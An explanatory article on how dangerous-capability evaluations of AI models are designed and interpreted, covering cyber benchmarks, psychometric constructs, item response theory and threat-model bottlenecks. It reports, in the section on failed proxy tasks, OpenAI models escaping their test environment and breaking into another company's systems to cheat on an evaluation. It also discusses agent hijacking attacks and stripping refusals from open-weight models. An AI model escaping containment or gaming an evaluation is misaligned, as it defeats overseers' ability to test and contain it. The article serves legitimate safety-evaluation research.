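# Measuring dangerous capabilities of AI models with psychometrics and security analysis

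## Dangerous capability evaluations and the three fields they draw on

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Government institutes, independent evaluators and the companies that build large AI models run these tests, and the results influence whether a company releases a model, delays it or adds safeguards. The methods come from three fields. Machine learning supplies benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, supplies ways to infer an underlying ability from scores. Security analysis describes who might attack, by what route and against what defences.

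Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and lists nine capabilities that could contribute to it, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to run copies of itself and earn money to keep them running). It separates capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This is why evaluators often switch off some of a model's safeguards before measuring its capabilities, and test the safeguards separately.

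### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own models. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, because a company's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a developer acting on its test results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its "Critical Capability Levels", the thresholds at which its safety framework calls for added safeguards, and concluded that the model reached none of them. But the model's cyber abilities had grown considerably since earlier versions, so Google committed to more frequent testing and sped up its work on mitigations.

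A result can also delay a release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would postpone publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone who has a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, can run it on their own machines, so a company can't recall them the way it can withdraw a hosted product.

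The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent open-weight models perform about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its model reports from the summer of 2026 use the name CAISI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

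It is uncertain how much of this work the public will see. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former government employees said in the story that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't check which results are supposed to lead to which actions.

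The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Security companies such as Irregular and data companies such as Scale AI also build and run tests.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best got about 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model. An accuracy score measures only part of that, because it shows whether the model's answers were right but not what a novice could do with them.

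In agent tasks, which are closer to real-world action, the evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line or a browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Most cyber evaluations now use agent tasks. In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail, for instance by getting it to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

An uplift study compares the performance of people who have access to an AI system with that of people who don't. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described an OpenAI study in which two groups planned a biological attack, and experts judged the plans of the group with a language model slightly better. What counts as uplift depends on the comparison. FedScoop explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, and by that definition a library gives uplift too. A questioner at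 Phuong's talk made much the same point about biology professors. A stricter definition, more useful for judging risk, counts only the improvement over what the person could do with other available tools.

Definitions differ on whether uplift studies count as capability evaluations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes them because they measure a system's effect on people, not the system itself. The broader definition, "can do, or help people do", includes them.

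### One cyber test through three fields

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates the predecessor of the model that Z.ai held back. One of its tests consists of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain hidden text. These challenges are proxy tasks, which are safe to run but useful only if they require the same skill as an attack on a real system. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points.

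That result is complete for benchmarking purposes, with a task set, a scoring rule (solved or not) and a percentage to compare with other models. Carro and colleagues would add the test conditions, including the exact version of the system, its tools and its computing budget, since changing any of these can change the score. The standard error can be reconstructed by treating the challenges as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, which gives √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or about 0.029. It accounts for chance in which challenges were drawn, but not for whether they were the right ones to set.

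A model's score depends partly on whether the test gives credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, another test in the same assessment, covers 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for each stage a model reaches on the way to a full exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the long attack scenarios in one suite, although it often got through the early stages. With partial credit, the same runs would have scored above zero.

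CAISI tested other models on the same two benchmarks:

| Model | Capture-the-flag, % solved | ExploitBench, % of stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 22 points on one test and by less than three on the other. Before deciding which gap is the real difference in cyber ability, a psychometrician would want to know what "cyber ability" means. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. A benchmark percentage is also a score, and treating it as a measurement of ability requires a similar explanation of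 how ability produces the score.

In psychometrics, the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as skill at developing exploits, is called a *construct*. It is also called a *latent trait* because it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from responses to *items*, the individual questions or tasks. *Reliability* is the consistency of results across repeated runs, different items or different graders. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct, and *criterion validity* is the degree to which the score predicts something outside the test, such as success against a real network. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a capture-the-flag set that mostly rewarded memory of published solutions might rank models the same way every time without measuring their skill at developing exploits.

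The psychometric step starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a success or failure in each cell. Averaging a row gives the percentage of items that model solved. Item response theory (IRT) uses the whole table to estimate item difficulty and model ability together. CAISI uses a version of this and reports cyber ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. If GLM-5.2 solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve that task about 91% of the time. If GLM-5.2 solves a task one time in ten, the stronger model should solve it slightly more than half the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scores close to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four months earlier. IRT can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only a subset of the capture-the-flag challenges and used IRT to estimate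 the rest of its score.

The error in an ability estimate depends on how much testing the estimate is based on. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, a wider interval than the models it is compared with, because its estimate is based on ExploitBench alone. Even that interval probably understates the uncertainty. The same document puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report from the same month gives 21.4 ± 0.9. Presumably the set-ups differed, and a standard error calculated within one set-up doesn't include variation between set-ups.

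Someone responsible for defending a hospital's network can't do much with either 39.3% or "about as able as Opus 4.6" until she also has a *threat model*, which describes who might attack, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. The same AI model could greatly help a criminal group that has no one able to write exploits, but add little for an intelligence agency that employs many people who can. Its effect depends on whether it relieves the attacker's *bottleneck*, the step that most limits that attacker's chance of success.

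The closest these assessments come to an answer is a test on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. UK AISI and CAISI think the path would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the path in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders put there on purpose. The models worked without human help in these runs, so the results don't establish what a person could do with a model's help that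 they couldn't do alone.

Unlike ordinary benchmarking, dangerous capability evaluations have to account for attackers who adapt. CAISI's agent hijacking tests show why, although they measured the models' own security rather than their dangerous capabilities. Publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept writing new attacks against each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. A fixed set of attacks would therefore have made GLM-5.2 look safer than the adaptive search did. Adaptation also affects the comparison with Opus 4.6, which runs on servers its developer controls, whereas anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can remove its refusals. Two models with equal ability can therefore differ in how much they change what an attacker can do.

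### How the fields came together

Testing came before much of the theory. By the time Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May 2023, OpenAI and outside testers had already tested GPT-4's cyber skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. That December, Google adopted the new term in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, which has a section on "dangerous capabilities". The models solved entry-level capture-the-flag challenges but struggled with anything that required longer exploration and planning.

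In 2024 Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller suite, covering persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, meaning a model's ability to reason about itself and alter the software around it. In her talk, she called the link between the evaluations and the threat models "very rough" and said that the suite still lacked tests hard enough that passing them would justify drastic action. She also reported that a few weeks of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, had raised the scores by roughly 30%, so a low score can be the result of too little elicitation.

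Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separately proposed using psychometrics in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, because nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task its users will think of. They suggested identifying a small number of constructs that explain performance across many tasks, building items to measure them, and checking that the test is reliable and valid. As evidence that such constructs exist in AI systems, they cited an analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for most of the variation. Those tasks tested general ability and included nothing hazardous. Wang and colleagues also warned against simply giving AI systems tests made for people, since even reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially alter a language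 model's answers.

Their boldest claim was that measuring the right constructs lets evaluators confidently predict performance on tasks they never tested. That would be extremely useful for dangerous capabilities, where no responsible evaluator can run the real task. But their evidence came from studies of humans, such as those in which cognitive ability predicts school grades, and whether it carries over to AI systems was an open question in 2023. CAISSI now lists checking benchmarks for construct validity and predictive validity among one of its teams' responsibilities.

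Together, the three fields imply an order of work. An analyst writes a threat model and finds the bottleneck in it. The bottleneck determines the construct to measure, such as skill at developing exploits, and the construct determines which tasks belong in the test. Evaluators run the model on the tasks and turn the responses into a score, which may or may not be based on an ability scale. They then gather evidence on whether the score measures the construct and predicts anything outside the test. A developer or regulator needs that evidence before they can sensibly compare the result with a threshold and decide what to do about the model.

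## Choosing what to measure from a threat model

Whether a task belongs in a dangerous capability evaluation depends on who might use the skill and for what purpose. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when evaluators don't consider this. Several groups have measured models' hacking ability with challenges from CSAW, a capture-the-flag competition. One CSAW challenge is to get through a maze with a standard search algorithm. Solving it demonstrates some knowledge of computer science, but a network's defenders learn almost nothing from the result about the danger they face.

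### From a decision to a proxy task

Gekker and colleagues start from the decision that the test will inform. In their running example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that she fears could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. This is a basic threat model, with an actor, a goal and a way AI might help. The official then narrows it to a *risk scenario* by adding details such as the targets and the time frame. She cares only about the coming year and her own jurisdiction, so she needs no nuclear scenario if there are no nuclear plants there. She also cares only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the facilities.

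Choosing insiders as the threat determines most of what the test should contain. Insiders can already program and know the systems, so help with programming or with researching the target from outside would make little difference to them. But they may not know how to get from one machine to the others on the network, which security specialists call lateral movement. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose lateral movement as the capability to test. If the official had worried about outsiders, the test would also have needed to cover research on the target.

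They also decide in advance that the system crosses the threshold if its code spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, an earlier version of the same advice, recommends setting a threshold in advance because experts will disagree about what counts as dangerous, and it is better for them to do so while designing the test than while looking at the results.

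A capability can matter without being a bottleneck. Gekker and colleagues also give priority to the hardest parts of an attacker's work and to skills that let the attacker operate on a larger scale. A fraudster who already writes convincing emails isn't limited by writing skill, but still gains a lot from software that writes a million of them.

The same steps work in biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording that covers these steps in a few sentences. The actors are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and their goal is to produce a dangerous pathogen. The stated assumption is that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so expert-level advice on technique from a model would be worrying. The proxy task is to answer troubleshooting questions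 about virology experiments. A reader who thinks the real barrier is something else, such as obtaining materials, can therefore give the troubleshooting result less weight.

Language models can't supply physical materials. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from a Washington research institute, uses nuclear weapons as an example. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges. Evaluators should therefore look for the tightest bottleneck that a model could ease, which may not be the tightest one on the path. CSIS also wants evaluators to report which physical constraints remain after the model has helped.

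Outsiders often can't check these choices. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of harm it tracks and sets capability thresholds to match. But an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and no third party validates them.

### A worked example with five stages

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends that a benchmark's tasks match the individual steps on a path to harm, so that together they indicate a model's chance of completing the whole path. Under some strong assumptions, the calculation is simple multiplication. Suppose a novice has to get through five stages, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The chance of getting through all five is

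0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0216, or 2.16%.

The table gives the most that an AI system could add by helping with one stage and nothing else.

| Stage | Novice's chance without AI | Overall chance if AI made this stage certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.32% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 21.60% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.60% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.70% |

The third stage is the bottleneck. A model that raises the novice's chance of passing it from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the overall chance, to 8.64%, while a model that makes the first stage certain raises the overall chance only to 2.4%. The effect depends on the ratio by which a stage's chance improves, so adding the same 0.3 to the fourth stage raises the overall chance only to 3.24%. Once a model lifts the third stage above 0.5, the second stage becomes the bottleneck, and a test built around the third is out of date.

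The multiplication assumes that passing one stage doesn't change the chance of passing another. With people this is doubtful, because someone who is good at one technical stage is probably good at the next. Suppose that one novice in ten has a talent for the work and always passes the second and third stages, while the others pass the second 44% of the time and never pass the third. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.1, but the overall chance is now 4.32%, double the earlier figure. If a model then gets a third of the untalented novices through the third stage, the average there rises to 0.4, as before. The overall chance rises to about 10.1%, which is 2.3 times what it was, whereas multiplying the averages would predict a fourfold increase. Evaluators could avoid this error by estimating the pass rate at each stage only for people who have passed the earlier ones, but a benchmark with a separate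 task for every stage doesn't do that.

The calculation also allows only one attempt per stage. An attacker who gets ten independent tries at the third stage gets through 65% of the time. A low success rate is a much stronger barrier if a failed attempt is expensive or alerts the defenders.

Methodologists worry most about the assumption that there is one fixed path. Suppose a shortcut replaces the three middle stages with a single very hard one, which a novice passes one time in 200. The shortcut's overall chance of success is 0.36%, so the analyst reasonably leaves it out of the threat model. Then a new model raises the chance of passing the hard stage to 20%. It doesn't help with the original third stage, so the bottleneck test detects nothing. Yet a novice who takes the shortcut now succeeds 14.4% of the time, more than six times the original figure.

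### Finding bottlenecks in attack data

There is no list of probabilities for real attackers, so Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to find the bottlenecks in cyberattacks from records of past ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they analysed over 12,000 instances in which attackers had tried to use AI, along with incident records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant. From these they chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, based on how common and severe each type was and how much AI might help with it. They divided attacks into the seven phases of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard scheme that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and drew up a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's accounts of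 how attacks had unfolded.

They then checked the list with a survey. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what each phase of thirteen high-impact attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, would cost a Google security expert of median skill to repeat without AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues converted days of work into dollars, added direct expenses, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total. Weaponization, the preparation of malicious code or another payload, had the largest average share of the cost at 36%, followed by reconnaissance at 19%.

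The other averages are harder to interpret. Exploitation averages 9.8%, delivery 8.3% and installation 3.2%. These are all below the 10% line, so they must include attacks in which the phase wasn't a bottleneck. A single case can also dominate an average. Leaving out SolarWinds cuts the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

A bigger difficulty is that a phase's share of the cost doesn't measure how likely it is to fail. If AI made a phase that takes 36% of the resources free, the attack would become about 1.6 times cheaper, whereas making the worst stage certain in the five-stage example multiplied the chance of success by ten. The two definitions can also pick out different phases, since the most expensive phase isn't always the one most likely to fail. Cost is a sensible measure for attackers who will succeed eventually and care about the price. For a novice who may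 never succeed, it could identify the wrong phase, especially when the estimates assume a professional's skills.

Even so, the analysis changed what the team tested. They chose 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), each testing one or more bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced, solved 11 of them. It did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40%, compared with about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Those rates come from small groups of challenges, but they support the team's complaint that most cyber evaluations concentrate on exploitation and neglect the rest of the attack.

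### Three kinds of assessment

Some assessments don't need a detailed threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on its members' practices, describes three kinds of assessment.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks than a model the developer judged safe enough to release without safeguards, the developer concludes that the new one is safe enough too. The benchmarks take only days to run, which suits models well behind the frontier. But the conclusion holds only if the earlier judgement was right and the benchmarks cover any new kind of ability the new model has, such as operating a computer.

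In a *bottleneck assessment*, developers test for the specific capabilities that experts think would remove a barrier to severe harm. They can argue that the risk is low if an important barrier would remain even with the model widely available. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this approach can fail. For example, experts may agree that thinking up novel biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that is bad at it may still help in ways nobody tested. Attackers can also combine models. In the five-stage example, one model might make the second stage certain to succeed while another raises the third stage's chance to 0.4. A novice has at most an 8.64% chance of success with either model alone, but a 17.28% chance with both.

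A *threat simulation assessment* covers a large part of the path from end to end. The subjects may be novices with and without a model, or an AI agent working alone, as in the simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI use. Because subjects attempt the whole sequence, evaluators don't have to assume which stage is the bottleneck, and the result reflects correlations between stages. These assessments are slow and expensive, and they are still not fully realistic. A study that gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal removes several obstacles that a real attacker would face.

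In principle, developers work through these from cheapest to most expensive, and turn to simulation when the model seems to help overcome every bottleneck they can find. In practice, they may run them in parallel, or use a simulation to check whether the bottleneck tests measured the right thing.

### What a failed proxy task shows

Developers mostly want to conclude that a model can't do a dangerous task because it failed a proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, object that this follows only if success at the proxy is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous, as with the shortcut in the five-stage example. The proxy doesn't have to be necessary to serve as a warning, because a model that passes a good proxy may deserve a closer look either way.

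A proxy skill is most plausibly necessary for a dangerous capability when the skill is basic. A model that can't write a simple program almost certainly can't write sophisticated malware. But the strongest models passed tests of basic skills long ago, and the harder and more specialised a skill is, the more likely it is that someone could cause the same harm without it.

Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption may be defensible for human misuse. Evaluators would need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which takes a lot of specialist knowledge and is especially difficult when the attacker is a well-resourced state. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how to justify the assumption for AI systems acting on their own, because a system might notice routes that people don't and follow them without the skills that the proxy tasks measure. The two cases are also harder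 to separate than they were in 2024, because a criminal can give a goal to a capable agent and use whatever route it finds.

The best reply is to drop the claim of necessity and treat the proxy as strong evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) do this for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. They recommend testing the easiest ways of causing harm first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. A proxy is then adequate if its tasks resemble the steps of the attack, or if performance on them strongly predicts performance on the attack for some other reason. Developers would support this with expert judgement and baseline experiments on how people at different skill levels do without the model.

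Goemans and colleagues write their claims as simply true or false, though they suggest attaching probabilities later. As an invented example, suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can do the dangerous task. Suppose also that the proxy is failed by 90% of models that can't do the task and 5% of models that can. If the model fails the proxy, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.4%. Failure is therefore useful evidence, even though a model can do the dangerous task without passing the proxy. If 40% of dangerous models would fail the proxy, the chance would drop only to 10%.

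So the disagreement is about how often a dangerous model would fail the proxy, and nobody can measure that directly without running the dangerous task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose an indirect method in which researchers measure how similar tasks are to one another and accept a proxy only if it predicts performance on other safe tasks within a set distance. Their example of strong prediction is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on tasks outside the data used to fit the prediction. That seems low as a minimum for a safety argument, since up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Researchers would also still have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

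Adding proxies helps with some errors. Gekker and colleagues recommend overlapping tests, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion. But if every proxy comes from the same threat model, none of them will cover a route that the threat model omits.

For such routes, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring. Developers would watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when they find one, and have a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. They admit that harm could outpace the monitoring and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Developers also can't take a model offline once its weights are public. Their reply is therefore reasonable for a hosted model that fails easy tests, when the concern is human misuse, but much weaker for a highly capable model with public weights.

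It also adds little to Barnett and Thiergart's account of autonomous systems, because Goemans and colleagues restrict their template to AI that assists human attackers. Evaluators can write a threat model in which the AI is the attacker. *PropensityBench* (2025) has one, but it gives the agent simulated dangerous capabilities and tests whether the agent chooses to use them, which doesn't help establish what an agent is unable to do. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems to get information that helped them cheat. The evaluation's designers presumably had not included that route in their threat model.

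## Defining a capability as a construct

A threat model may identify exploit development as the skill to test, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as having that skill. Suppose a model attempts one capture-the-flag challenge 100 times and obtains the hidden text in three of those runs. Two evaluators who disagree about what a capability is could report opposite conclusions from these same results. One would say the model can do the task because it has done it, and the other would say it can't because it nearly always fails.

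Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. That theory affects what an evaluator concludes from the three successes and what she should check next.

### Expected accuracy

The simplest theory equates capability with expected accuracy, the share of tasks of some kind that a model would solve on average. It comes from classical test theory, in which an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson think nearly all current AI benchmarks assume it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that make the observed score a good estimate of expected accuracy: the test data are independent of the model (so the model can't have trained on them), the tasks are independent draws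 from a single population, and there are enough of them.

In the example, the estimated success rate on the one challenge is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 8.5%. The model's expected accuracy on a set of 20 challenges that includes this one is about 95% if it always solves the other 19, and 0.15% if it never does. Expected accuracy has no built-in pass mark, so neither figure determines whether the model "can" solve the challenge it passed three times.

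More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't remove every error. Jo and Wilson point out that a language model's performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. All 100 runs used the same phrasing. If that phrasing made the model perform unusually badly, another thousand runs would still give a misleading estimate.

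Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They imagine someone with no theory of heat who tests a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five of the eight react, so the person reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher percentage, but the number depends on which indicators the person happened to use.

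### A latent trait

Item response theory treats capability as a trait inside the model that explains its successes across tasks. A common version gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is discrimination, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a success rate of 3% puts the model's ability about 3.5 units below the difficulty of the challenge. On CAISI's scale, the gap is about 600 points.

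On this account, the model has some of the ability, but less than the challenge requires. The 100 runs don't show how much it has, since a weak model on an easy challenge and a strong model on a very hard one could both succeed 3% of the time. Evaluators need results from other tasks and other models to distinguish these two cases.

A variant replaces the single trait with a list of skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. Jo and Wilson describe these *cognitive diagnostic models*, which allow for slips (failing despite having the skills) and guesses (succeeding without them). The three successes would most naturally be guesses by a model that lacks at least one skill. The evaluator also has to decide how skills combine. A task that requires all of them resembles an attack in which every stage must succeed, while a task that requires any one of them resembles an attack with several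 alternative routes, where a model can lack most of the skills and still succeed.

### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* starts from how philosophers analyse human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, in which the model reliably succeeds across varied instances of the task whenever it tries. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

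They also propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when an evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't. For example, a model told to answer "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will also answer "57" to 24 + 34, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

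To apply this to the cyber task, the evaluator needs to look at the 97 failures. If 95 of them were refusals, the model tried five times and succeeded three times, a rate of 60%. With so few attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%. If all 97 were serious attempts, the model isn't reliable under those conditions, though it might be under others. The evaluator also needs to check whether the model developed an exploit in the three successes or repeated a published solution. Changing the vulnerability slightly would help to show which it did. She also needs to test the model on other challenges, because reliability on one wouldn't establish a general skill.

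Defining a capability requires deciding how reliably a model must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about training models to reason, sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving them. Tasks below a tiny threshold ε are effectively impossible, and those above a higher threshold δ count as capabilities, which excludes "lucky guesses". A task the model solves 3% of the time falls between the two unless the evaluator sets δ very low. The paper places tasks in this range at the frontier of the model's learning. Occasional success may therefore be a warning about what further training could achieve, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can train.

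### A disposition

Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure fragility, an engineer varies the force and records when the glass breaks. The equivalent for an AI system is the function

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of v given π and θ. Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as obtaining the hidden text. π stands for the properties of the context that affect whether it happens. For a cyberattack, these could include the length of the exploit chain and the novelty of the vulnerability. θ stands for the system's own hidden properties, and it is broader than the single ability score in item response theory. Evaluators keep the system fixed, vary π, and record how the probability of v changes.

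The 3% result is then one point on a curve. Suppose the challenge takes six steps and two models each solve it 3% of the time. Model A solves five-step challenges 95% of the time, while Model B solves even one-step challenges only 5% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Someone who can do one of the steps without help could get a nearly reliable attack out of Model A, but almost nothing out of Model B.

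This account also suggests that evaluators could study tasks too dangerous to run by measuring a model on safe tasks and extrapolating. Engineers similarly estimate the strength of a bridge's materials without making the bridge collapse. Extrapolation works only if the same properties make both kinds of task difficult. Voudouris and colleagues call finding such properties the primary scientific challenge, and concede that nobody yet knows which features of a cyber task make it hard for a language model. They reject most uses of item response theory in AI because those uses infer difficulty from the models' own scores. A security analyst would learn more from this account than from the others, but nobody can yet apply it to most dangerous capabilities.

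### Capability and propensity

The same formula covers propensities. For Voudouris and colleagues, a capability depends on the task's demands, while a propensity depends on incentives, such as whether the user gives a moral justification or whether the system appears to be observed. If a model solves a challenge 80% of the time when the prompt describes a training exercise, but 3% when it describes an attack on a hospital, the difference is in propensity, because the technical task is the same.

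*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities by how each affects success on a task. More capability always helps, but too much or too little of a propensity can hurt. The paper models the effect of a propensity with two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, which leave a band of propensity levels where success is likely. In its example, a system has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. When the band has no upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability.

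The tests covered harmless traits, including colour preference, risk-taking and willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either alone. An attacking agent might plausibly also need a middling level of risk-taking to succeed, since an overcautious agent would never act and a reckless one would set off alarms.

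Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces its propensity to attempt harmful tasks and leaves the underlying ability largely intact, because a little further training or a suitable prompt can undo the effect. Their own definition runs into difficulty if the training works perfectly and no prompt could ever make the model try. Many people would then say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. For such cases, they suggest amending the definition to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success.

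Effort is harder to classify. Some recent systems choose how much computation to spend on a problem, and Jo and Wilson suggest modelling this as a "deliberation propensity". If the model in the example failed 97 times because it gave up early, its low score reflects both its skill and its persistence. A security decision should depend on whether an attacker could easily make the model persist. If adding "keep going" to the prompt would raise the success rate to 50%, the original 3% badly understates the threat.

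### Whose capability it is

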